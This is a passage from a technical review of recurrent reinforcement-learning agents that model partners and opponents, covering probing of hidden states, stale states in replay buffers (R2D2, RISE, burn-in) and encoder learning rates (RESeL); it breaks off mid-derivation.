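Here $h_t$ has one component per move, $x_t$ marks the opponent's latest move, and $\lambda$ is between 0 and 1. With $\lambda = 1$, $h_t$ counts the opponent's past moves, which Zhou and colleagues describe as statistically optimal against a fixed opponent. A GRU trained on reward matched the count's performance within hundreds of episodes.

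Setting $\lambda$ below 1 gives older moves less weight, which the agent needs when its partner changes in Overcooked. In the Left/Right game, with $x_t$ equal to +1 or −1 and $\lambda = 0.9$, the average hidden state settles at 6 against type L. If type R then replaces type L, the average falls to zero after about 7 steps, compared with 300 for the plain count. However, this weighting leaves the agent less certain about an opponent that never changes.

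Zhou and colleagues also simulate a car on a two-lane road behind another driver, who may be fast or slow and may change lanes rarely or constantly. Over a mixture of drivers, the average result is −227.5 for a policy that always tries to overtake, mainly because of crashes, and −71.1 for one that always stays behind. It is −57.3 for a policy that estimates the driver's type and then chooses between overtaking and staying behind. The comparison measures the benefit of recognising the driver, but it does not show that a network would learn to do so, because the researchers wrote the adaptive policy by hand.

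An agent can also keep a record of the past outside its network. In another of Zhou and colleagues' examples, a speaker sends a two-letter message, one letter at a time, to a mover without memory. The mover goes to position 4 if the first letter is A and to position 5 if it is B. Its position then records the first letter, so it can combine that letter with the second and head for the correct target. Zhou and colleagues call this "state-based bookkeeping". A network without memory is therefore not always a clean baseline, because its agent may be storing information in the environment. Adding randomness to the agent's movements makes such bookkeeping harder.

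### Good teamwork without a partner model

Agents that train together may not need to model one another, because they can settle on fixed habits. *Remembering the Markov Property in Cooperative MARL* (Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues, 2025) describes a game in which four agents each choose an action, predict the others' actions, and share a reward equal to the accuracy of the predictions. Agents with neither observations nor memory scored 9.23, close to the 9.97 of recurrent agents that saw their neighbours' last actions, even though the game seems to require a model of the other agents. Each agent had learned to stick to certain actions, which made it easy to predict. In the recurrent agents, mutual information between the hidden state and the chosen action was low, so their actions hardly depended on memory.

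When Tessera and colleagues replaced two of the four agents with fixed-policy agents that followed other patterns, the recurrent agents' score fell from 9.97 to 4.80. They then trained new agents alongside two such partners from the start. These partners cycled through the actions from a random starting point each episode, so the agents couldn't predict them by relying on a habit agreed in advance. Recurrent agents now did best, ahead of agents without memory, and their hidden states shared much more information with their actions. Blind agents failed to predict the cycling partners.

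As in the Overcooked study, whether the same kind of network models its partners seems to depend on what the task rewards. A high score in a standard benchmark is therefore poor evidence of partner modelling. In two-player Hanabi, which researchers often use to test reasoning about other players, Tessera and colleagues found that networks without memory did almost as well as recurrent ones. Mon-Williams and colleagues avoided the problem of shared habits by using partners that did not learn alongside the agent.

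### Information that is present and information that is used

A successful probe shows that the hidden state contains some information, but the agent's actions may not depend on it. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) shows that, in language tasks, probes recovered grammatical properties such as tense about equally well whether or not the network had needed them for its task.

A probe may also compute some of the information it appears to read from the hidden state. Researchers can check for this by training a second probe on the raw observations and comparing its accuracy with that of the hidden-state probe. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) applies this check to language models playing games. A linear predictor given only the game's visible features estimated the opponent's action frequencies almost as well as a probe of the model's internal state. It predicted the opponent's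 type no better than chance, while the internal probe did much better. The model itself must therefore have done some of the computation needed to identify the type.

Neither check shows that the agent uses the information. For that, a researcher has to change the hidden state and observe what the agent does. Suppose the network has DRQN's output layer, with weights $w_a$ for each action $a$, and the researcher adds a vector $p$ to the hidden state, scaled by a number $\alpha$. The difference between the values of two actions $a$ and $a'$ then changes by

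$$\alpha\,(w_a - w_{a'})^{\top} p$$

If $p$ points in a direction that the output layer ignores, this is zero and the agent's immediate choice stays the same.

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, ran a successful intervention of this kind on an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. Probes of the agent's recurrent layers predicted where it would later walk and push boxes far better than probes of the raw observation did. They then built levels with a short route and a long one, and added the probes' vectors to the hidden state to steer the agent onto the long route. In the last recurrent layer, this redirected the agent's walk in 98.8% of attempts, compared with 27.8% for random vectors of similar size. For redirecting a box, the figures were 80.6% and 4.1%. These representations concern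 the agent's own plans, but the method would work equally well for a partner's traits.

*Do Model-free RL Agents Represent Each Other's Intent?* (2026), a blog post, reports a less clear result from a small experiment in which two agents each had to reach a goal through one of three corridors without colliding. A probe of one agent's hidden state could identify its partner's intended corridor. Its F1 score, a measure of accuracy where 1 is perfect, rose from 0.344 at the start to 0.903 by step five. But adding the probe's vector to the hidden state barely changed the agent's behaviour. The agents also shared weights, so the probe may have picked up something about the common network rather than an inference from the partner's movements.

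A failed intervention like this one doesn't show whether the agent uses its partner's type. Suppose two components of the hidden state both store the type as +1 or −1, but the output layer reads only the second and the probe relies only on the first. Changing the first component then has no immediate effect on the action values, even though the agent uses the type. If the second component held something else, the probe would be just as accurate and the intervention would fail in the same way, but the agent would not be using the type.

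Researchers can also disable parts of the network. Jiang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Neural basis of cooperative behavior in biological and artificial intelligence systems*, trained pairs of recurrent agents to coordinate the timing of their actions. Information about the partner became more prominent in the agents' networks with training, and disrupting units that encoded the decisions to "hold" or "proceed" impaired cooperation. Because those units represent the agent's own upcoming action, the result does not show that the agent relies on a model of its partner. UCLA Health's *Study finds parallels between biological and artificial intelligence social behavior* describes related work in which researchers disrupted activity patterns shared by two interacting agents, and social behaviour fell substantially. Those patterns reflected what the agents were doing at the time rather than a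 lasting trait such as speed.

Mon-Williams and colleagues report no interventions on the hidden state. For future work, they suggest starting an episode with the final hidden state from an earlier one with the same partner, to see whether the agent adapts faster. Swapping partners would be a sharper test. If an agent starts with the hidden state from an episode with a fast server but now faces a slow one, it should at first assign the new partner to serving. If it ignores the stored information, it should behave the same whichever partner the hidden state came from.

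### Gains from recurrence when nothing is hidden

A recurrent agent may also score higher for reasons unrelated to hidden information. Sokoban has no other agents, and the whole board is visible at every step, so there is nothing hidden to infer. When Bush and colleagues made their agent stand still for five steps before its first move, its internal plan improved and it solved more levels, because the recurrent layers kept computing on the unchanged board. R2D2, a recurrent Q-learner that trains from a replay buffer, also improved on games where the screen shows almost everything.

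Networks without memory can also outperform recurrent ones, as Tessera and colleagues found with simulated robots in which different agents control different body parts. They suggest this is because the current joint angles and velocities already determine the best movement.

The difference in performance between a recurrent agent and one without memory therefore includes both the benefit of inferring hidden facts and any other effect of the architecture. An experimenter could separate the two in Overcooked by giving both agents the partner's cooldowns as an input. Any advantage the recurrent agent still had could not come from inferring its partner's speed.

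## What goes wrong when hidden states are stored in a replay buffer?

A recurrent Q-network that learns from replay usually trains on sequences cut from the middle of an episode, so each one needs a starting hidden state that summarizes everything before the cut. The learner can save that state when it collects the data, but its weights change before it replays the sequence, so the saved state may no longer be valid for the current network. It can recompute the state with its current weights, but only by processing the episode from the first step. Starting from zeros is simpler, but it discards all the information about the partner that the agent had gathered before the cut.

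The experiments comparing these options all use single-agent tasks, so they give only indirect evidence of how much the choice matters when the hidden information is another agent's type.

### How a saved state goes out of date

In the Left/Right game, the encoder added 1.386 to its hidden state $h$ for each Left and subtracted 1.386 for each Right, and the network computed its belief as $1/(1+e^{-h})$. Suppose that more training produces a network that adds or subtracts 2.773 instead and halves $h$ before computing the belief. The old and new networks give the same action values for every complete history, but after two Lefts the old hidden state is 2.773 and the new one is 5.545.

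Now the learner replays a sequence that begins after two Lefts, where the correct value of Left is 0.765. If it loads the saved state of 2.773, the new network halves it to 1.386, as if it had seen only one Left, and values Left at 0.68. If it starts from zeros, it values Left at 0.5. The table shows these values over the next replayed moves.

| Starting state | At the start | After one more Left | After a Left and a Right |
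|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.765 | 0.791 | 0.765 |
| Stored by the old network | 0.680 | 0.765 | 0.680 |
| Zeros | 0.500 | 0.680 | 0.500 |

One more Left shrinks the error from 0.085 to 0.026 for the stored start and from 0.265 to 0.111 for the zero start, because each further Left changes the belief less. But the hidden state stays one Left short with the stored start and two Lefts short with the zero start for the rest of the sequence, so a Left followed by a Right brings back the original errors.

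Recurrent state staleness is caused by representational drift, a change in what a network's internal vectors mean. As in the example, drift can happen without a change in behaviour. *Continual-learning rules shape representational drift* (2026) examined recurrent networks at successive training checkpoints, outside reinforcement learning, and found that hidden states kept changing while performance stayed stable. When training included replay of earlier material, hidden states became gradually less similar as the checkpoints got further apart. Without replay, states from distant checkpoints were nearly uncorrelated.

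Starting from a stored state can even be worse than starting from zeros. If the new network subtracted from its state for Left and added to it for Right, it would treat the saved 2.773 as evidence for type R. It would then value Left well below 0.5, although the correct value is 0.765.

### What a wrong starting state teaches

Starting from a hidden state of zero harms training less than you would expect from its errors in the table, which are larger than those of the stored state. Suppose sequences begin at random points and the two types are equally common. Playing Left then earns 0.5 on average at the first step, so 0.5 is the right value for a hidden state of zero. After one replayed Left, 0.68 is likewise the right average given what the network has processed. The network therefore learns correct values for short histories, but it never trains on more evidence than fits into one sequence.

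Training on stale hidden states can make the network learn wrong values. The new network produces a hidden state of 2.773 after one Left, when another Left is worth 0.68. But a stale 2.773 in the buffer comes from an episode with two Lefts, where Left earns 0.765 on average. If half the training examples with this hidden state are stale, a predicted value of about 0.72 minimizes the squared error, so the network learns to overvalue Left after a single Left.

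The zero start creates a similar conflict when the beginning of an episode differs from the middle. A partner that cooperates until the learner cheats, and never again afterwards, is certain to cooperate in round one. In a sequence cut from the middle of an episode, the learner may have cheated before the cut, so the partner may no longer be cooperating. If the first observation does not distinguish the two situations, the network has to give them the same value, because its hidden state starts from zero in both cases.

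### Zero start and whole episodes

Hausknecht and Stone compared two ways of training their recurrent Q-network, DRQN. The first method picked a random point in a stored episode, set the LSTM's state to zero and trained on a short sequence from there. The second trained on the episode from beginning to end, carrying the hidden state forward. Both methods produced agents with similar performance across a set of Atari games, so Hausknecht and Stone used the first, which was simpler, for their reported results.

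The difference was probably small because they backpropagated through only ten steps and Atari games mostly test short-term memory. They acknowledge that starting from a zero state makes it harder for an LSTM to learn anything that spans more steps than the training sequence, but they cite evidence that LSTMs can learn a function on short sequences and then apply it to longer ones. For example, once the Left/Right encoder has learned to add the same amount for every Left, it can keep counting long after the tenth move.

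An early gesture may affect the reward only in round ten. If training sequences last five rounds, none contains both the gesture and that reward, so the network gets no training signal to remember the gesture.

Replaying whole episodes solves this in principle. Every sequence starts at the beginning of an episode, when the agent's memory was actually empty, so the buffer doesn't need to store hidden states that could become stale. If the learner also backpropagates through the whole episode, the gradient from an error in round ten reaches the hidden-state update in round one.

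Replaying whole episodes becomes less efficient as episodes get longer. To train on step 900, the learner must first process the 899 steps before it. Implementations also usually pad the shorter episodes in a batch with empty steps. If a batch contains one episode of 1,000 steps and 63 of 100 steps, about 11% of the padded batch is real data. Consecutive steps also resemble one another, so a batch of a few long episodes is less varied than the same number of steps drawn from many places in the buffer. Replay is used partly to avoid such correlated data.

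### Stored states

Saving the hidden state allows the sequences to be short while keeping information from earlier steps. An LSTM with 512 units carries 1,024 numbers from one step to the next, which takes about 4 kilobytes of memory at 32-bit precision, but the learner needs only one saved state per sequence if it fixes the cut points in advance.

Han, Doya and Tani (2019), in *Self-Organization of Action Hierarchy and Compositionality by Reinforcement Learning*, used stored states in a task that depends on memory. A simulated robot had to visit a red, a green and a blue target in that order, with no signal to indicate which came next. Episodes lasted up to 128 steps, but training sequences covered only 25, so many began after the robot had already visited a target. The robot still learned to complete the task in more than 95% of episodes.

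Han and colleagues argue that staleness does little harm because the buffer eventually discards very old data, but their settings make this explanation doubtful. The buffer held 500,000 steps and the network trained once every two steps, so a full buffer covered about 250,000 updates. With uniform sampling, the average saved state would be about 125,000 updates old. More likely, the network's hidden states drifted slowly, perhaps because its learning rates were low, or the network recovered within the 25 steps. They did not compare stored states with other options, so the result shows that stored states can work, but not that they were necessary.

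Even when a stored state isn't stale, training from it can't teach the network to remember anything new from before the start of the sequence, because backpropagation stops there. In the gesture example, a sequence that starts in round six might load a hidden state that happens to contain the gesture, and the value layers can then learn to use it. But if the old network did not store the gesture, the error in round ten cannot train the network to store it.

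The learner could also keep the stored states up to date. Schlegel and colleagues used the gradient of the loss to adjust them along with the weights, but found little difference from leaving the states stale.

### Burn-in

With burn-in, the current network first processes the opening steps of a sequence without training on those outputs. The hidden state it reaches becomes the starting state for the rest of the sequence. Burn-in can start from zeros or a stored state.

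Whether this repairs a bad start depends on how fast the network forgets. Consider the encoder with fading memory, $h_t = \lambda h_{t-1} + x_t$. If two copies process the same moves from different starting states $h_0$ and $h'_0$, their difference after $n$ steps is

$$h_n - h'_n = \lambda^n\,(h_0 - h'_0)$$

The table gives the share of the initial error that remains.

| $\lambda$ | After 20 steps | After 40 steps | After 160 steps |
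|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 12% | 1.5% | almost 0 |
| 0.99 | 82% | 67% | 20% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

At $\lambda = 0.9$, 40 steps are plenty. The plain count in the last row never recovers, so the errors in the Left/Right example persist. Burn-in from zeros therefore works less well the longer a network retains evidence about its partner, and it works worst when the network retains that evidence for a whole episode.

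Schiller, Heinrich and colleagues (2026), in *Tuning the burn-in phase in training recurrent neural networks improves their performance*, analyse burn-in for networks that predict time series. They cut the data into short sequences, start each with a hidden state of zeros and leave the first $m$ outputs out of the loss. They bound how much worse the resulting network can be than one trained on the full data. The bound depends on how the burn-in length compares with the network's rate of forgetting. In some of their experiments, tuning the burn-in reduced the prediction error by more than 60%. A longer burn-in is not always better, because it leaves only $N-m$ outputs to train on in a sequence of $N$ steps.

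Implementations differ in whether they backpropagate through the burn-in steps. Schiller and colleagues do, excluding only the early outputs from the loss, so an error late in the sequence can still change how the network processes an early input. If the learner instead stops the gradient at the end of burn-in, a gesture in those steps can influence the starting state, but the network won't learn to store it.

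Burn-in and stored states are easy to combine. Seyedsalehi and colleagues, for example, save a stretch of earlier history with each sequence, along with the hidden state from the start of that stretch. In the Left/Right example, if the learner starts from the stale state and uses the third Left as burn-in, training begins with an error of 0.026 instead of 0.085.

### The R2D2 experiments

*Recurrent Experience Replay in Distributed Reinforcement Learning* (Kapturowski, Ostrovski and colleagues, 2019) contains the best-known comparison of these methods. Its agent, R2D2, is a Q-network with an LSTM. Many copies of the agent, called actors, play at the same time and send their experience to one replay buffer, from which a single learner trains. The learner trains on sequences of 80 steps. In the final version, it first processes 40 burn-in steps, a third of the total, only to produce a starting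 state.

To measure the effect of a bad start, Kapturowski and colleagues defined the Q-value discrepancy. Let $\hat\theta$ be the current weights and $q(h;\hat\theta)$ the vector of action values that the current network computes from hidden state $h$. Let $h_{t+i}$ be the state saved at step $t+i$ when the actor collected the data, and $\hat h_{t+i}$ the state that the current network reaches at that step during training. Then

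$$\Delta Q = \frac{\lVert q(\hat h_{t+i};\hat\theta) - q(h_{t+i};\hat\theta)\rVert_2}{\big|\max_{a,j}\, q_a(\hat h_{t+j};\hat\theta)\big|}$$

Both terms in the numerator use the current weights, so $\Delta Q$ isolates the effect of the hidden states from ordinary changes in the value estimates. Dividing by the largest action value in the sequence makes $\Delta Q$ comparable across tasks with different reward scales. $\Delta Q$ was calculated for the first and last steps in the sequence on which the network trains.

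They compared the methods on several tasks from DMLab, a collection of first-person 3D environments in which the agent sees only part of its surroundings:

- The zero start had by far the largest discrepancy. It was much smaller at the end of a sequence than at the beginning, but still larger than with a stored state.
- Burn-in from zeros reduced the discrepancy at the first trained step but had little effect on the last. It noticeably improved performance.
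- Stored states reduced the discrepancy more and improved performance more consistently.
- Stored states with burn-in had the smallest discrepancy at the last step and the most reliable gains in performance.

Longer sequences alone do not explain the benefit of burn-in. In informal tests, training on every step from a zero start did worse than burn-in, even with sequences as long as the burn-in and training parts combined. Kapturowski and colleagues suggest that the first outputs after a zero start are so inaccurate that training on them damages the network.

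The discrepancy $\Delta Q$ is an imperfect measure of staleness because it uses the saved state as its reference, and that state may itself be stale. In the Left/Right example, suppose the replayed sequence has two steps, the second after one more Left. For the stored start, $\Delta Q$ is exactly 0 at the first step because $\hat h_t$ and $h_t$ are the same vector, although the value of Left is wrong by 0.085. At the second step, the true error falls to 0.026 but $\Delta Q$ rises to 0.06, because the network has moved away from the stale reference. For the zero start, $\Delta Q$ falls from 0.37 to 0.11. The measure is therefore somewhat biased towards stored states. The performance results are stronger evidence, and they also support using stored states.

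Staleness also depends on how fast new data arrives. When Kapturowski and colleagues cut the number of actors from 256 to 64, the learner made more updates before the buffer's contents were replaced. The mean parameter lag, the number of updates between recording a step and replaying it, rose from about 1,500 to about 5,500, and the Q-value discrepancy also rose. A laboratory that runs the same algorithm with fewer actors may therefore have a worse staleness problem.

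Another test limited how far back a trained agent's memory could reach while it played. This hurt the agent trained with stored states more than the one trained with zero initial states, which shows that the stored-state agent relied more on its memory. This matters for opponent modelling because an agent trained with zero initial states may learn to do without long-term memory even when its architecture could support it.

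The complete agent scored four times the previous best result on 57 Atari games and exceeded human-level performance on 52 of them. It also matched the best result on 30 DMLab tasks. These scores reflect the whole system, including its scale, so they do not measure how much stored states and burn-in contributed.

### RISE

Recomputing hidden states from images is slow mainly because every past image must pass through convolutional layers; the LSTM itself is fairly fast. RISE, the method introduced in *Recurrent Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Have to Be Slow* (Clark, Evers and Hare, 2025), instead passes each image once through a fixed network, usually a pretrained image classifier, and stores the resulting 512 numbers in the replay buffer. Because the network is fixed, these encodings cannot go stale.

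For each training example, the LSTM runs over the last 160 encodings with its current weights. A second set of convolutional layers, which does learn, processes only the current observation:

$$Q(s_t,\cdot) = \omega\big(\,\mathrm{sigmoid}(\Omega\,\psi(e_{t-k},\dots,e_t)) \odot \phi(o_t)\,\big)$$

Here $e_t$ is the fixed encoding of the image at step $t$, $\psi$ is the LSTM, $\Omega$ is a layer that enlarges the LSTM's output, $\phi$ is the trainable convolutional network, $\omega$ is the set of final layers, and $k$ is the context length of 160. The multiplication lets the LSTM scale the current image's features up or down, much as DRPIQN's policy features do. Training updates only the action value at the current step.

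With the settings of the original papers, RISE needs 512 passes through the learning convolutional layers per batch and R2D2 needs 15,360. But R2D2 also updates 5,120 action values per batch, compared with 256 for RISE, so it needs 3 passes per updated value and RISE needs 2. RISE's larger advantage is that it can give every updated value a long context without a very large batch. In R2D2, the first trained step has only the 40 burn-in steps as context, apart from whatever the stored state contains.

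Clark and colleagues added RISE to a strong non-recurrent Q-learning agent and raised its overall Atari score by 35.6%. They then tried to improve the LSTM's starting state, but neither storing its states nor running it over another 80 steps before the 160-step context had much effect on performance. When they replaced the fixed encodings with saved outputs of the agent's own changing image layers, the saved encodings went stale, but performance fell only slightly.

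### Why the results may differ

RISE already contains a long burn-in, which is probably part of the explanation. Its LSTM processes 160 steps before it produces the one output that matters, whereas R2D2 with a plain zero start state trains on outputs immediately after the reset. If a network forgets its start state within 160 steps, improving that state makes no difference.

The tasks also differ. RISE's test of starting states used five Atari games with three training runs each, and Atari rarely requires long memory. When Clark and colleagues varied the context length, performance stopped improving somewhere between 80 and 160 steps. R2D2's methods differed on DMLab tasks that hide much more from the agent. RISE's current-image network also receives four frames at once, so it can detect motion without the LSTM. Errors in the hidden state may therefore matter less.

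RISE does not seem to have avoided staleness by replaying only recent data. Its buffer held about a million steps and the network trained once every 64 steps, so a full buffer covered about 16,400 updates. Under uniform sampling, a stored state would be about 8,200 updates old on average, older than in either of R2D2's two settings. However, the agents used different networks and batch sizes, so their updates are not equivalent.

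How far back the evidence lies matters most when an agent has to remember its partner. If an episode lasts no more than 160 steps, running the encoder over the last 160 steps covers all of it, and the correct starting state is the one at the start of the episode. DouZero's LSTM similarly reprocesses the last fifteen moves. Many games used to study opponent modelling have small grids or short feature lists as observations, so reprocessing them takes little compute even without fixed encodings. In longer episodes, a partner's early behaviour can fall outside the context, and the agent can then recover it only from a stored state or by reprocessing the whole episode. R2D2's results are a better guide to such cases than RISE's, although neither study tested them.

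### The target network's starting state

Q-learning with a target network needs two hidden states for each sequence, one for the network in training and one for the older copy that computes the targets. The two networks have different weights, so they may encode the same history differently.

In the Left/Right example, suppose the target network still uses the old code, in which each Left adds 1.386. The saved state of 2.773 is correct for the target network, although it is stale for the main network. If the learner instead gave the target network the main network's correct state of 5.545, which represents four Lefts in the old code, the target network would value Left at 0.798 instead of 0.765. In a game where later rewards count, this error would enter the training target, and bootstrapping would pass it on to the values of earlier actions.

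Schlegel and colleagues start both the main and target networks from the main network's stored state, and list this choice among those that future work should test. R2D2's target network also processes the burn-in, so it can adjust the starting state to its own weights. This is safer than copying the main network's hidden state at each step, but it doubles the number of passes through the convolutional layers.

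### Staleness in PPO

Hidden states can also go stale in PPO, although it does not keep a long-lived replay buffer. PPO collects a batch of data with the current policy and discards it after several passes. The first update changes the weights, so every later update on that batch uses hidden states from a slightly older network.

The lag is far smaller in recurrent PPO than in R2D2. In one of the tasks in *Generalization, Mayhems and Limits in Recurrent Proximal Policy Optimization* (Pleines, Pallasch and colleagues, 2022), Mortar Mayhem, the agent memorises a series of movement commands and then carries them out in order. For this task, they split each batch into eight parts and passed over it four times, making 32 updates, so the hidden states were at most 31 updates old.

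Pleines and colleagues tried recomputing the hidden states between passes, along with the advantages (PPO's estimates of how much better an action was than expected). Performance improved slightly in Mortar Mayhem and a second memory task, but they consider the gain too small to justify processing all the data again. They note that K. Ndousse got more promising results in an earlier experiment with refreshing hidden states in PPO.

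Their test was unlikely to show a large effect from stale hidden states, because the training sequences in both tasks were as long as the episodes. Most sequences therefore started at the beginning of an episode, with the hidden state set to zeros. A sequence needed a saved state only if its episode was already under way when a round of data collection began. A stronger test would cut long episodes into short sequences, so that most sequences depended on a saved state.

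## Why is the recurrent encoder unstable and costly to train off-policy?

A recurrent encoder can still be hard to train when its starting state is correct. It uses the same weights at every step and feeds its hidden state back into itself, so a weight update that hardly affects the first step can change later steps a lot. In *Efficient Recurrent Off-Policy RL Requires a Context-Encoder-Specific Learning Rate*, Luo, Tu and colleagues (2024) attribute the instability of recurrent off-policy learning to this effect. Their method, RESeL, gives the encoder a much lower learning rate than the other layers, which makes its weight updates smaller.

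### How a small weight change grows

Suppose the old and new networks process the same inputs. Let $\varepsilon$ be the most that the update can change the output or the next hidden state in a single step, if both networks begin that step with the same hidden state. After one step, their hidden states differ by at most $\varepsilon$. In the next step, part of this difference carries over and the changed weights add up to $\varepsilon$ more. If each step multiplies a difference between hidden states by at most $K_h$, the difference $d_t$ satisfies

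$$d_{t+1} \le K_h\, d_t + \varepsilon$$

When $K_h$ is below 1, adding up these contributions gives a bound on the difference between the two networks' outputs, $y_t$ and $y'_t$:

$$\lVert y_t - y'_t \rVert \;\le\; \varepsilon + K_y\,\frac{1-K_h^{\,t}}{1-K_h}\,\varepsilon$$

Here $K_y$ limits how strongly the output reacts to the hidden state. The bound is $\varepsilon$ at $t=0$, grows with every step and eventually levels off.

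The encoder with fading memory shows how large the effect can be. Write it as $h_t = \lambda h_{t-1} + w x_t$, and suppose an update changes $w$ by 0.01. If the other agent always plays Left, the hidden state changes by these amounts:

| $\lambda$ | After 1 move | After 10 moves | After 100 moves | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.065 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.096 | 0.63 | 1.00 |
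| 1 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 1.00 | none |

Mixed moves would partly cancel. Still, the encoders that retain evidence about a partner longest are also the ones that magnify weight changes most.

The last row falls outside the theorem, which requires $K_h$ below 1. Luo and colleagues argue that GRUs and LSTMs meet this condition because their gates lie between 0 and 1, but this range does not guarantee it, since the old hidden state also affects the gates and the proposed new content. If $K_h$ were above 1, differences could grow exponentially.

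One experiment measured the effect by applying a single update to a trained policy for a simulated walking robot that observes only velocities, then comparing its actions before and after. With the same learning rate for all layers, updating the encoder changed the first action about as much as updating the other layers did. By step 20 the change was five times as large, and after about 250 steps it levelled off at roughly ten times its initial size. A policy without recurrence would need a learning rate of 0.006, twenty times the usual one, to change that much in one update.

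Such shifts are especially harmful in Q-learning because they also move the training targets. A target network delays this but does not prevent it, because its weights eventually follow the main network's. When all layers had the same learning rate in two robot tasks, the value loss stayed high and reached extreme values late in training.

Two standard remedies for unstable recurrent networks did not solve the problem. Gradient clipping, which scales down large gradients, kept runs from breaking down but did not improve performance. When Luo and colleagues instead stopped backpropagation after 32 steps, some runs still broke down. Both remedies limit the gradient, but even a modest weight update can change the outputs a lot by the end of a long sequence.

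### A lower learning rate for the encoder

RESeL sets the encoder's learning rate to one thirtieth of the rate for the policy's other layers. In most tasks, the rates are $10^{-5}$ for the encoder, $3\times10^{-4}$ for the other policy layers, and $10^{-3}$ for the value network's other layers. At the lower encoder rate, the change in the robot's actions stayed roughly level throughout the episode. Lowering the rate for the whole network would also limit the changes, but the other layers would learn too slowly.

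On the walking robot, with the other layers' learning rate at $3\times10^{-4}$, encoder learning rates between $5\times10^{-6}$ and $10^{-5}$ gave the highest final return. Rates below this range lowered the return less than rates above it. The best encoder rate was usually in the same range in seven other tasks. Using a single rate for all layers did better in only one of the eight tasks, and only slightly.

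RESeL averaged 2,471 across these tasks, compared with 1,462 for the earlier recurrent learner of Ni, Eysenbach and Salakhutdinov. But RESeL also uses eight critics and a newer kind of encoder, and it trains on whole episodes, so this gap does not isolate the effect of the learning rate. The tests that varied only the learning rate are better evidence of its effect.

Ni, Derman and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, also needed a slow encoder. They study offline learning, in which the agent learns only from a fixed dataset. Their method, NEUBAY, learns 100 models of the environment from the data and trains a recurrent agent on experience from these models. During play, the agent has to work out which model fits, much as a learner works out which opponent it faces.

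Their simplest test is a bandit task, a repeated choice between two options with unknown chances of reward. The dataset covered only one option, so the agent had to try the other during its 100 rounds. In larger robot-control tasks, they fixed the learning rate of the layers above the encoders at $10^{-4}$ and tried encoder rates from $3\times10^{-7}$ to $10^{-4}$. Encoder rates of $10^{-6}$ and $3\times10^{-7}$ gave the best results on seven datasets.

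Ni, Derman and colleagues suggest that a low learning rate also limits the overestimation of action values, a serious problem when an agent cannot test its estimates. Their results therefore do not show how much of the benefit comes from preventing weight changes from growing over time. They also had to tune the learning rate for each dataset by testing agents in the real environment, which is often impossible in offline learning.

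Feedback through time is probably not the only reason that a lower learning rate for the encoder helps. Luo and colleagues report that the lower rate also stabilised a version of RESeL with a transformer encoder, which passes no hidden state from one step to the next, so their bound does not apply to it.

### When the representation shifts under the policy

Any update to an encoder changes the inputs that later layers receive for the same history. Those layers were trained on the old inputs, so they may perform poorly on the new ones. Recomputing hidden states fixes staleness but does not remove this mismatch.

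Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Scrutinize What We Ignore*, call this problem task representation shift. They train agents offline on many related tasks. An encoder turns some experience from a task into a representation $Z$, which the policy takes as an input. They update the encoder and the policy alternately.

Let $Z_1$ and $Z_2$ be the representations before and after an encoder update, and let $Z^*$ be the ideal one. Let $G$ be the gain that the policy update would bring if the policy received $Z^*$. The return is then guaranteed not to fall if

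$$G \;\ge\; \frac{2R_{\max}L}{(1-\gamma)^2}\;\mathbb{E}\big[\,2\,|Z_2 - Z^*| + |Z_2 - Z_1|\,\big]$$

where $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward and $L$ limits how strongly the policy reacts to the representation. Earlier analyses left out the last term, the size of the shift itself. Because of this term, an update that brings the representation closer to the ideal can still break the guarantee if it moves too far at once. The condition is too strict to use as a practical threshold, since at $\gamma=0.99$ the fraction is $20{,}000\,R_{\max}L$, and returns can rise even when the condition fails.

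Zhang and colleagues compared the usual schedule, one encoder update per policy update, with four alternatives. The usual schedule did not give the best final performance. Updating the encoder only at every second or third policy update improved on it more often than updating the encoder two or three times in a row. With four alternatives, at least one might have done better by chance, but the benefit of updating the encoder less often is consistent with RESeL. Pretraining the encoder and then freezing it worked clearly worse, so the encoder needed to keep learning alongside the policy.

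Their encoders learn to distinguish tasks through a separate objective, so the results apply only indirectly to implicit opponent modelling. A recurrent Q-network instead uses one value loss to update the encoder and value layers together, but the gradient for each layer still assumes that the others stay fixed.

### Settings that make a recurrent learner competitive

Ni and colleagues, whose recurrent agents rivalled specialised methods in most environments, found that earlier studies had configured their recurrent baselines in very different ways, with context lengths (the number of steps in each training sequence) ranging from 1 to 2,048. The table shows how much a single change could matter. TD3 and SAC are off-policy actor-critic algorithms, and SAC also rewards the policy for staying somewhat random.

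| Change | Task | Return before | Return after |
|---|---|---|---|
| TD3 to SAC | Four-legged robot, velocities hidden | 311 | 2,124 |
| Context of 64 to 5 steps | Walking robot, positions hidden | 121 | 264 |
| Context of 64 to 400 steps | Running robot, target speed hidden | −85.2 | −74.6 |
| LSTM to GRU | Walking robot, friction and density hidden | 766 | 931 |

Ni and colleagues chose the tasks where each kind of change made the largest difference, so these are extreme cases. On average, using a GRU or an LSTM as the encoder made little difference. The best context length varied by task, and they recommend starting with a medium length such as 64.

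Luo and colleagues later trained on the same walking robot with hidden positions and got better results from whole episodes than from 64-step segments. Their low learning rate for the encoder may explain why this differs from the earlier result. If long sequences hurt the earlier agent mainly by making training unstable, a shorter context would have helped it despite discarding useful information. Shortening the context to stabilise an opponent-modelling agent may likewise remove evidence the agent needs.

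Separate encoders for the actor and critic also mattered, and RESeL keeps them separate too, at the price of running two encoders.

The recurrent agents used experience efficiently but took a long time to train. For the same number of simulated steps, they took 17.5 times as long as one specialised method, though they trained five times faster than another. They also did worse than a specialised method on two tasks in which a robot had to discover which direction to run in. Off-policy algorithms did worse there even when they received the direction as an input, so memory was probably not the cause.

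### What each encoder stores and recomputes

Clark and colleagues note that researchers often avoid recurrent off-policy learning because it is computationally demanding. Training is slow in large part because a GRU or LSTM needs the previous hidden state before it can compute the next one, so a graphics processor cannot work on all the steps of a sequence at once.

Linear recurrent units and state-space models avoid this bottleneck by making the update linear in the hidden state:

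$$h_t = A_t h_{t-1} + b_t$$

Here $A_t$ and $b_t$ do not depend on $h_{t-1}$. Two steps in a row then combine into one step of the same form:

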